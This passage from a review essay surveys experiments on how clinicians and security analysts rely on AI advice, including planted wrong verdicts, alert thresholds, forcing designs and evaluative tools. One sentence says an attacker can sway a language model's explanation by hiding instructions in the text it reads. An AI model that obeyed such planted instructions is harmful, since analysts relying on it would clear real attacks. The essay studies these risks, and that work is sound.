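| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Experience made almost no difference to the mammogram ratings when the AI's suggestion was right. A hospital that tested the system mostly on easy cases, where the AI rarely errs, might therefore conclude that junior and senior radiologists use it equally well. Experience helped only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Some of them might have misrated those images without a suggestion, but the fall in accuracy is so large that this is unlikely to be the only reason.

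Without AI, these radiologists were right far more often than the physicians in the skin experiment, so the result is a better test of resilience to wrong suggestions. But the experiment tested only suggestions, so it doesn't show whether an explanation would have made the problem better or worse.

In the aneurysm experiment, by contrast, the false findings did not reduce the number of scans that very experienced readers rated as unremarkable. Perhaps an expert can look at a marked spot and recognise a harmless variation, whereas a BI-RADS category gives her nothing specific to check. This would fit the verification account, in which an explanation helps people who can easily confirm or refute it. But there were only three readers at each level of experience, so the contrast may also be due to who took part.

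### Who gains from a correct explanation

Expertise could also affect how much people benefit when the AI is right. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Everyone reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a written finding and a correct suggested diagnosis. On half of the images, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The advice was labeled as coming from an AI system for some participants and from a radiologist for others.

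The arrows raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 points (p = 0.04) and that of the radiologists by 3.4 points (p = 0.12). Gaube and colleagues conclude that non-specialists benefit considerably, but the gains differ by only 2.3 points, and they didn't test whether that difference was more than chance. The radiologists also had less room to improve, since their accuracy was about 95% with arrows and advice labelled as AI.

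A bigger problem is that participants answered by saying whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis, which was always right, so agreement counted as accuracy. The results would have looked the same if the arrows had just made people more willing to agree with anything. Gaube and colleagues accept that their participants would probably have followed wrong advice too, as many did in *Do as AI Say*, the earlier experiment with the same X-rays.

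In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested both correct and misleading explanations, but only on novices. They randomly divided 111 medical students, who had not yet started their main clinical placements, into three groups of 37. Each student answered 25 questions in the style of the American licensing exam with no explanation, a correct explanation or a misleading one. The misleading explanations often combined true premises with a false conclusion.

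Misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. Students got 21% of the questions right without an explanation and 23% with a correct one. Guessing would give 20% on questions with five options, so most of the material was probably too hard for them.

Readers may need some knowledge to use a correct explanation but none to believe a wrong one. That would also fit the results from Khanna and colleagues, whose more advanced students did gain from explanations when the AI was right. But the asymmetry in the trial by Teng and colleagues is puzzling, because if a persuasive text could steer students to a wrong answer, an equally persuasive one should have steered them to the right one. Another team should repeat the trial before medical schools assume that correct explanations are useless to beginners.

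### Knowledge of the disease, the tool and AI

Researchers use "expertise" to mean several kinds of knowledge, which may protect people in different ways. A person can have any one of them without the others. If the radiologist assessing the lung nodule knows the disease, she can tell whether an irregular edge is a good reason to suspect cancer. If she has used the tool for a year, she may know that its scores are often wrong near blood vessels. If she understands AI, she knows what she can't conclude from a heat map.

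Knowledge of the disease is the best-supported factor, and the knowledge that helps seems to be quite specific. In a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists (*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*), misleading AI estimates nearly halved the diagnostic accuracy of early-stage trainees on cancers, but had no clear effect on advanced trainees who had completed a placement in breast imaging. The early-stage trainees chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of cancers even when the AI was right, so they probably lacked the knowledge to judge its estimates.

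A job title is a poor measure of this knowledge. Gaube and colleagues classed emergency physicians as non-experts at reading X-rays. Xu and colleagues treated primary care physicians as experts in an experiment on skin disease, although these physicians were correct only about one time in nine. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports an experiment in which qualified radiographers were not significantly more accurate than students. The researchers suggest that newly qualified radiographers may perform much like final-year students, which would make a difference between the two groups harder to detect.

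Few of these experiments tell us much about experience with the tool, because most participants had never used it before. Xu and colleagues did adjust their results for "human-AI collaboration experience", but the questionnaire behind that name asked whether participants found the AI reliable, trustworthy or harmful. It measured trust. Other evidence suggests that experience can affect people in opposite ways:

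- *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the trial by Teng and colleagues, contrasts it with a study that followed students over time and found that working with AI helped them learn to appraise its output.
- *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, the mammography experiment with 92 radiologists described earlier, recorded past use of such tools because a senior radiologist warned that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older systems and might distrust a new one.

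Knowledge of AI is distinct from expertise in medicine or security. A junior SOC analyst with a degree in machine learning may know more about models than a senior colleague but less about attacks. In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, participants who rated their knowledge of AI more highly were more accurate, even after adjustment for specialty. But accuracy in that experiment meant agreeing with advice from the AI or the radiologist, so these participants may just have been more willing to accept it.

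NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They diagnosed six invented patients and could choose to consult GPT-4o. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one group, and that group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower. The course didn't make physicians immune to wrong advice, but it may still have helped, because the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

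Knowing about AI can even give people new reasons to trust an explanation too much. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared how people with and without an AI background responded to simulated robots that explained their moves. One robot gave only numbers, without saying what they meant, and both groups trusted the numbers more than was warranted. People with an AI background tended to assume that the numbers reflected a logical process they could analyse, while some of the others thought the robot must be intelligent because they couldn't understand them. The participants were neither clinicians nor security analysts, and the study recorded their opinions, not their decisions. But a data scientist who chooses a sepsis tool for a hospital might be reassured by an explanation such as "lactate +0.21" for a similar reason, although the number doesn't show whether the model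 is right about the patient.

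## Experiments with security analysts

Few security experiments have given working analysts wrong advice, and many have used students or other stand-ins. The most informative experiment is a trial of phishing triage in which professional analysts received some verdicts that the researcher knew were wrong.

### Wrong verdicts in a phishing queue

Employees report suspicious emails to their company's security operations center (SOC), and most are harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent that labels each email malicious or not malicious and writes a short rationale. For *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), James Bono of Microsoft recruited 167 analysts from outside Microsoft, who each classified 25 real emails.

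One group worked without AI on a randomly ordered queue of emails. A second group saw the agent's verdict on the main screen and could open its rationale in a text file, and their queue began with the emails the agent had labelled malicious. A third group got the emails in the same order as the second but saw no sign that an AI was involved.

The agent had classified all the emails correctly, so Bono planted two errors in each queue by labelling one attack not malicious and one harmless email malicious. He gave each mislabelled attack a rationale that suited its content. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 notice came with the agent's rationale for clearing a real one.

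| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' error | Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, wrongly cleared | Missed the attack | 17% | 46% |
| Attack, correctly flagged | Missed the attack | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Raised a false alarm | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | Raised a false alarm | 35% | 14% |

Analysts with AI missed far more of the attacks that the agent had cleared (p = 0.001), but its false alarms had no clear effect on them. One possible reason is that analysts without AI already flagged almost half of the harmless emails that set off those false alarms, so there were fewer correct judgments for the agent to change. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, by contrast, biased scores mostly led clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients didn't have.

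The trial doesn't show how much the rationales contributed, because no group saw verdicts without them and Bono doesn't report how many analysts opened the file. The order of the queue may also have mattered, because an analyst who had finished the emails labelled malicious could expect the rest to be harmless. The third group's misses would help separate this effect, but the paper doesn't give them.

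Microsoft's product closes emails it classifies as harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono supports this partly because analysts usually agree with those verdicts. But when analysts were shown a wrong "not malicious" verdict, they still caught 54% of the attacks. If the agent flags 80% of attacks, as in the experiment, analysts who review only the flagged emails will catch about 70% of all attacks. If they review the others too, they will catch about 81%. Whether the extra 11 percentage points are worth the time depends on how much harm a missed attack does.

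### When an unlikely attack is worth investigating

Suppose a missed attack costs 50 times as much as a needless investigation, and the probability that an alert is a real attack is p. Dismissing the alert has an expected cost of 50p. Investigating it has an expected cost of 1 − p, since the work is needless only if the alert is harmless. Investigating is therefore cheaper when 50p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/51, or about 2%. The general formula is:

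threshold = cost of a needless investigation ÷ (cost of a needless investigation + cost of a missed attack).

An analyst could easily dismiss an alert well above this threshold if it is labeled "low confidence". Suppose 100 alerts each have a 6% chance of being an attack. Dismissing them all would miss six attacks on average, which would do as much harm as 300 needless investigations. Investigating them all would lead to only 94 needless investigations on average. The label accurately describes the model's estimate, but it sounds like advice to move on. A clearer label would be "6% chance of attack; investigate above 2%".

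The finance laptop in the earlier example has the same problem. Its "benign: 91%" label leaves a 9% chance of an attack, which may or may not justify an investigation:

| Cost of a missed attack, in needless investigations | Threshold | Email with a 5% risk | Laptop with a 9% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | Dismiss | Dismiss |
| 10 | 9.1% | Dismiss | Dismiss, narrowly |
| 50 | 2.0% | Investigate | Investigate |

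This also means it was reasonable for the analysts with AI in Bono's trial to accept the agent's "not malicious" verdicts without much checking. They earned four points for identifying an attack and one for identifying a harmless email, so their threshold for calling an email an attack was 20%. Bono had told them that about 95% of those verdicts were right, which put the risk of an attack at about 5%, well below the threshold. Their pay also depended on speed.

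On the 20 emails in each queue that the agent had cleared, analysts with AI lost an average of about 4.5 points to errors, compared with 7.3 for those without it. If the penalty for a missed attack had been 50 points, analysts with AI would have done worse, losing an average of 25.7 points compared with 15.2. The two groups would have lost the same number of points if the penalty for a missed attack had been about 14 times that for a false alarm. The same behaviour could therefore be sensible in the experiment but dangerous in a SOC.

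*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes showing analysts a calibrated probability and a recommendation that gives more weight to missed attacks than to false alarms. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the idea on a public set of network records, counting each missed attack as ten false alarms. With a 50% threshold for flagging an attack, one model missed 27,400 attacks and raised 12,034 false alarms. With calibrated probabilities and a 9.1% threshold, it missed 77 attacks and raised 18,007 false alarms, which reduced the weighted total of errors by 93%.

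No people took part in this test. To represent an analyst who trusts raw confidence scores too much, Chowdhury and Tanvir use a rule that escalates an alert only if its score is at least 70%. The results show the consequences of such a rule, but not whether analysts follow it. Their proposed display also has a safeguard that escalates alerts with a probability between 45% and 55%, which they define as uncertain. The safeguard never changes a decision because these alerts are already far above the 9.1% escalation threshold. They have designed a study with 40 participants but left it for future work.

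How well a threshold works depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are. If a model gives alerts a 1% chance of being attacks when 5% of them are, its users will dismiss alerts they should investigate. The calculation also assumes that the team has time to investigate every alert above the threshold. When it doesn't, a needless investigation may mean that nobody looks at another alert, so it does more harm and the threshold should be higher.

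### Comparing explanations and wording

The trial closest to a comparison of explanations is *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025). Its 24 participants, half of them security analysts and half graduate students, each triaged 16 simulated alerts. They saw four kinds of explanation, with four alerts for each:

- With a confidence bar, they classified 65% of alerts correctly.
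- With a written rationale of two or three sentences, they classified 71% correctly.
- With a counterfactual, which might state that an alert would get a lower priority if its source address weren't on a list of known threats, they classified 78% correctly. Sliders let them change some of the inputs.
- With a hybrid, which showed a confidence bar and a rationale they could open, they classified 82% correctly.

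The hybrid and the counterfactual were significantly better than the bar or the written rationale alone. Written rationales were the fastest, at 16.7 seconds per alert, while counterfactuals took 21.2 seconds and felt like the most work. A counterfactual shows an analyst what the verdict depends on, which may be worth the few extra seconds.

Rajhans had no group without explanations and doesn't report results separately for right and wrong advice, so the higher accuracy may come from people accepting more correct recommendations. The "trust calibration" measure is only a questionnaire score for trust. Participants changed their initial decision most often with the hybrid (23% of the time). Rajhans describes these changes as justified, but counted every change, whether or not it corrected an error. Rajhans, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, presents the resulting design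 guidelines as preliminary.

Other experiments suggest that the tone of an explanation affects trust. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, gave 34 people a language-model assistant for judging emails and 24 people one for judging network traffic. None were professional analysts, although the second group studied or researched cybersecurity. The assistants sometimes made mistakes of their own, and participants more readily accepted answers that sounded certain, whether or not they were correct.

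Tariq and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, also report that the assistants improved performance. But participants judged only three emails or two traffic samples with help. In the traffic task, everyone worked alone first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) studied how trust changes over a sequence of alerts. Some alerts were clearly benign or malicious, while others were borderline or misleading, and the AI's recommendations were not always right. Some participants accepted more and more of the recommendations and spent less time on each decision. Others, who had encountered an error early on, kept checking and overriding the AI after it improved. Both groups were more likely to accept recommendations with assertive wording than those with hedged wording.

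This is a plausible account of how the same tool can lead to both over-reliance and under-reliance, but the evidence is thin. Some participants were not security analysts, and the paper reports neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests. Everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some participants could have encountered an early error. Assertive wording may also have appeared on the alerts that were easier to judge.

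*ContextBuddy* (2025), also from CSIRO, tests a tool that selects information relevant to an alert and presents evidence for and against each type of event, without recommending an answer. Thirteen non-experts judged four alerts in each condition. With the tool, their correct decisions rose from 34 to 45 out of 52 (65.4% to 86.5%). The alerts included some low-confidence cases that the AI got wrong, but 52 decisions are too few to study those cases separately.

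The other results in *ContextBuddy* come from simulated analysts, programs that learn by trial and error which decisions earn a reward. These results can show that the selected information is useful for classifying alerts, but not whether a selection that leaves out the important log entry would mislead a tired person.

### Trials of commercial assistants

Vendors have supported larger trials, which mostly measure speed and average accuracy. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024), Edelman, Bono and colleagues gave randomly chosen participants Microsoft's assistant for tasks such as summarising an incident and analysing a script. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate* reports that analysts new to the profession were 44% more accurate and 26% faster with it. Experienced analysts were 7% more accurate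 and 22% faster, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft Copilot for Security Increases the Efficacy of Security*.

Junior analysts may have gained more because they had more to learn from the assistant, or because they copied more of its output. Copying would be dangerous when the output was wrong, and these averages don't distinguish between the two possibilities.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy Speed and Consistency* (2025) reports a trial of a product from Dropzone AI. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the 148 participants worked in SOC and incident-response roles. They investigated two alerts, one about unauthorised access to stored files and one about failed logins. Participants who had the product were 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurate. Dropzone supported the project, though the Alliance says the company did not influence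 the findings. The figures combine results for all the product's advice, so they can't show how analysts respond to its errors.

Marketing can make such results sound stronger than they are. Microsoft (2026) cites "independent" trials in which users of its phishing agent gave verdicts that were 77% more accurate. That figure matches Bono's trial, and Bono works for Microsoft. It refers to a rise in the F1 score from 0.53 to 0.93 in a scenario where the agent makes no mistakes and analysts review only the emails it flags, so every email they see is an attack and they can't raise a false alarm. With the planted errors, the gain was 48%.

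### Evidence an attacker controls

Attackers may redesign an email to get past an AI system, whereas a tumour doesn't change its appearance in response to one. Bono gives a sample rationale in which the agent cites the sender's domain, the branding and the unsubscribe options as reasons for clearing an email. The agent may well have been right, but a phisher can copy a company's branding and add an unsubscribe link, and an analyst who checked such a rationale against the phishing email would find both.

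This is a reason to be careful about applying clinical results on explanations that people can check to security. A dermatologist who confirms that a lesion has an irregular pigment network learns something about the lesion, because nobody put the network there to mislead her. But an attacker can add an unsubscribe link to make a phishing email look legitimate, so an analyst who confirms that the link is there hasn't shown that the email is legitimate.

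The value of such evidence can also change quickly. About 12% of the reported emails in Microsoft's live sample were malicious. Suppose that last year, 80% of harmless reported emails had an unsubscribe link, compared with 10% of malicious ones. Finding an unsubscribe link would then have divided the odds of an attack by eight, reducing a 12% risk to 1.7%. This is just below the 2% threshold, so an analyst would have dismissed the email.

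Now suppose attackers learn this and put a link in 80% of their emails. The link no longer distinguishes attacks from harmless emails, so the risk remains 12%, six times the threshold. A model trained on last year's emails would still estimate 1.7%. The analyst would be wrong to dismiss the email, even if the model's explanation correctly showed that the link lowered the score and she confirmed in a second that the link was there.

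An attacker who finds a malicious email that the AI marks as safe can send it to thousands of people, so last month's error rate may be a poor guide to this month's. Clinical models can also become outdated, for instance when a hospital changes its scanner, but that change isn't aimed at the model's weaknesses. An attacker may also influence a language model's explanation by hiding instructions in the text it reads.

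The sender of an email can't normally edit the company's asset database or reply on behalf of the backup team. An explanation that cites either source therefore gives the analyst a better check than one that cites the email itself, unless the sender has already broken into the database or the team's accounts.

### What remains untested

None of these experiments gave working analysts the same verdicts with and without an explanation and then reported how they handled the wrong ones, so we don't know whether explanations help analysts reject bad advice. We also can't calculate RAIR and RSR for professional analysts from the published results, because Bono's participants saw the agent's verdict before they answered, and Rajhans doesn't report whether changed decisions went from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

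Researchers have also not yet compared how junior and senior analysts handle wrong explanations under time pressure. Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically, but doesn't report their accuracy separately. Bono recorded experience but doesn't report over-reliance by experience level. His groups were too small for a reliable comparison anyway, since the group with AI included only 11 people with less than a year's experience and 19 with more than three years, and each saw one wrongly cleared attack. If juniors missed 55% of such attacks and seniors 35%, a trial would need roughly 90 people at each level to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

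Researchers could add time pressure to experiments with analysts, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did in pathology. Medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. They replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in about 7% of AI-assisted assessments, with or without time pressure, but their errors seemed larger under time pressure. Analysts might respond differently, especially if a long queue of alerts makes them skip checks.

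Experiments with students may exaggerate how much security analysts over-rely on AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did a task from their own work than in studies with online workers or unfamiliar tasks. But the participants in the phishing trial were professionals doing a familiar task, and they still missed many of the attacks that the agent had cleared.

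Researchers could also plant more realistic errors. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) analyses 6,235 alert investigations that AI agents carried out without a human analyst. Wrong verdicts from tests like this and the reasons the agents gave for them would be better material for an experiment than rationales borrowed from other emails. Some of the verdicts would be on attacks that had fooled an AI, which may also be harder for analysts to recognise.

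## Experiments on when advice appears and how much effort it demands

Most of the experiments described so far changed only the explanation. Designers can also change when the advice appears, what the operator must do before accepting it, and whether the AI gives a verdict.

### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement, such as a checklist or a pause before a doctor commits to a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) borrowed the idea from medicine and tested it on 199 lay people recruited online. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by stating how much carbohydrate they saved and how similar they were in flavour. In a quarter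 of the questions, it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. Three forcing designs delayed them:

- In "on demand", participants had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- In "update", they answered alone and could then revise their answer.
- In "wait", they saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.

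The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 points (p = 0.003). On a stricter measure, which also counted the choice of replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with forcing, participants did far worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

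The first row is less encouraging than the other two. Forcing added 19 points when the AI was wrong but almost nothing overall, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The rounded averages imply that their accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. On these figures, forcing would raise average accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 21% of the time. The five-point loss is a rough estimate and may be due to chance, but a study of over-reliance can easily miss this kind of under-reliance.

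Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off, in which the designs that reduced over-reliance most got the worst ratings. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises this as people finding effective forcing frustrating or cumbersome, but the ratings were milder than that. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but not significantly less trustworthy or less appealing, and no more difficult. People who liked and trusted the AI did tend to do worse when it was wrong, but this may reflect differences between people more than differences between designs. A 15-minute session also can't show whether a radiologist would tolerate a 30-second wait on every scan for a year.

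Forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among those with a high need for cognition, and from 3% to 6% among the rest, which was not a significant rise. But on the easier task of picking the right ingredient, the first group gained 21 points and the second gained 17. The evidence for unequal benefit therefore depends on fully correct answers, which few participants in either group gave.

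Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* suggests that forcing may be more acceptable in high-stakes work, because people in such jobs tend to enjoy reasoning. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a psychiatry experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of whether a patient would become violent, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Pausing may not help someone predict violence if they have no further evidence to examine, whereas someone assessing a meal can check the photograph again for ingredients such as potatoes.

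### Harder to accept or easier to check

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* directly compared forcing, which makes advice harder to accept, with making advice easier to check, the approach that follows from the verification account. Lay participants looked for the shortest path through a network (264 people) or corrected spelling and grammar (210 people). Some saw a full explanation of the AI's suggestion, and others saw a partial one and had to work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In tasks like these, where a reader can follow the whole solution and find the mistake, withholding part of it seems to waste people's effort.

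The benefit of a full explanation depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test and advice from an AI that was right on six out of ten. Participants who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its errors and accepted 62.5% of its right answers. Those who also saw a language model's explanation corrected 47.5% of the errors and accepted 89.2% of the right answers.

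That is one of the few results where written explanations helped people both accept good advice and reject bad advice, though each group had only 20 people. The paper also gives identical test statistics for error correction and overall accuracy, so one set was probably copied by mistake. On visual puzzles, which required inferring a missing panel from a pattern, people with written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the errors. Logic questions contain all the information a reader needs to test the argument, but patient cases and security alerts rarely do.

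### A traffic light for doubtful advice

A designer can also try to direct effort to the cases that need it. The trial described earlier shows how much there is to gain. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

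If the other three cases were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors was about twice the average, or 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT.

In the June 2026 preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a remedy on 72 physicians with AI training. Each physician assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases again contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw a nudge, a change to the interface that steers people without restricting their choices. The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each recommendation.

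According to the trial registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light's color depends on the average confidence that three language models give the recommendation. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the usual accuracy is 88% and the three ratings are 95%, 80% and 77%, the average is 84% and the light is red, although 84% might sound reassuring on its own.

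Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases would have risen by about 15 points, roughly half the estimated loss in the earlier trial. But the average combines cases with right and wrong advice, and a red light on a correct recommendation could lead a physician to reject it. The trial also tested both parts of the nudge together, so either part might have produced the whole gain.

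The light may have performed better on planted errors than it would on ChatGPT's own. Three capable models can probably spot a mistake that a researcher has inserted into another model's answer. But they may share a mistake that the model makes itself, because they learned from similar text, and the light could then be green. A physician who had learned to follow the light would be more likely to accept that mistake than one who had never seen it. A better test would use errors that ChatGPT made on its own and report what physicians did at each colour.

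### Showing the evidence without the verdict

An AI tool can also leave the last step of the reasoning to the operator, as two-factor retrieval partly does. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed physicians a chest X-ray, the AI's diagnosis and four other X-rays that physicians had confirmed as having that diagnosis. The physician is supposed to accept the diagnosis only if the patient's image resembles the four. Unlike a heat map, the examples don't depend on any account of how the model works.

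The 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 images with an AI that was right about two-thirds of the time.

| What physicians saw | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four confirmed examples | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues conclude that retrieval worked best, with an overall accuracy of 70%, but that figure matches the result for right advice alone. Weighting the results for right and wrong advice by how often the AI was right gives about 55%, compared with 52% for a bare diagnosis, and the uncertainty around each figure is far larger than the difference between them. The retrieved examples had no visible effect when the AI was wrong. Wrong advice didn't lower accuracy either, but as with the primary care physicians in the skin experiment,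 when people are right only a quarter of the time, their accuracy has little room to fall.

One weakness of the design is that all four examples show the diagnosis the AI has already chosen, so a physician can find a resemblance to each without asking whether the image looks more like something else. Federico Cabitza and colleagues address this with contrasting explanations, in which the AI gives reasons for each of the competing answers and the clinician chooses between them.

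In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller argues that when a tool recommends an answer and then explains why, people tend to either accept the recommendation or ignore it. He proposes an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the operator suggests hypotheses and the tool provides evidence for and against each, without recommending one.

Suppose a 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with sudden chest pain and breathlessness. An ordinary tool might show "Heart attack: 74%" and the three findings that raised the score. An evaluative tool prompts the physician to enter a diagnosis she is considering, without showing one of its own. When she enters "heart attack," the tool displays the first row of this table.

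| Hypothesis | Evidence for | Evidence against | Test that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Smoker; slightly raised troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle | Normal heart tracing; pain is worse when he breathes in | Second troponin test |
| Blood clot in the lung | Swollen calf; low oxygen; fast pulse | No recent surgery or long journey | CT scan of the lung arteries |
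| Tear in the aorta, the body's main artery | Sudden, severe pain | Equal pulses in both arms | CT scan of the aorta |

Pain that worsens with breathing doesn't fit a heart attack well, so she enters a clot and gets the second row. The tool also displays a note that a clot can raise troponin too, by straining the heart. The troponin result that seemed to support a heart attack therefore doesn't distinguish between the two conditions, but the swollen calf does. She can confirm every entry at the bedside or in the record, and she orders the scan of the lung arteries.

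She never thinks of a tear in the aorta. Doctors often give blood thinners for the other two conditions, but blood thinners can be dangerous if the aorta has torn. If the tool waits for her to enter the third hypothesis, it won't help her notice that she has missed one. If it adds the row itself, it has started to recommend diagnoses, and she may assume that the three rows cover every possibility, as the radiologists who saw GPT-4's lists of five diagnoses may have done.

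Listing points for and against a diagnosis in two columns can also make a weak case look balanced. A language model can generate points in favour of almost any diagnosis, and three trivial points in favour take up more space than one decisive point against. The tool would need to show how much each finding changes the odds.

Miller's paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. The evidence for showing both sides is thin and comes mainly from the ten-clinician trial in the review by Ud Din and colleagues and the small ContextBuddy experiment with non-experts. Neither shows whether a busy clinician or analyst would enter a second hypothesis when the first one looked good enough.

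### Which should come first

Operators who answer before seeing the AI's output can compare it with their own independent opinion, but they may then give too little weight to advice that contradicts them. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared answering before and after seeing the AI's output in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. In the trial, 70 American physicians, almost all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose one, and proposed next steps.

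In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis from the start. In the human-first group, 43 answered alone, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI could also produce a table of agreements and disagreements with a short critique of each diagnosis.

Physicians scored 85% in the AI-first group and 82% in the human-first group. The human-first group's unaided first answers had scored 75%. The difference between the two groups was not significant (95% interval from 1.7 points in favour of human-first to 7.6 in favour of AI-first), but the trial could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most directly.

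This is the best evidence for AI-first among clinicians, but the trial's conditions favoured that order. The AI alone averaged 87%, well above the unaided physicians, and the researchers planted no errors. Whichever order makes physicians defer more to the AI will do well in such a trial. In the human-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after the AI's advice and fell in 8%. The AI-first group has no equivalent figures because its physicians gave no answers before seeing the advice.

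The trial also exposed a problem with the human-first order. The model received the physician's answers along with the case, and its output tended to match them even though it was instructed to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of human-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. The 3% is oddly low, since those physicians had seen the AI's list before writing their own, so the exact difference may not be reliable. Still, a physician using the human-first order may mistake a repetition of her own diagnoses for a second opinion. Developers can prevent this by running the model on the case before giving it her answer.

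Other evidence for AI-first suggests that advice can arrive too late to help much. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic tools in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. In another of the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the answer of an AI that they knew to be right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 49.8%. With each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale, the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer fell by 42%. Some of that resistance may have been sensible, since confident people are often right. Seeing an explanation after the AI's answer raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

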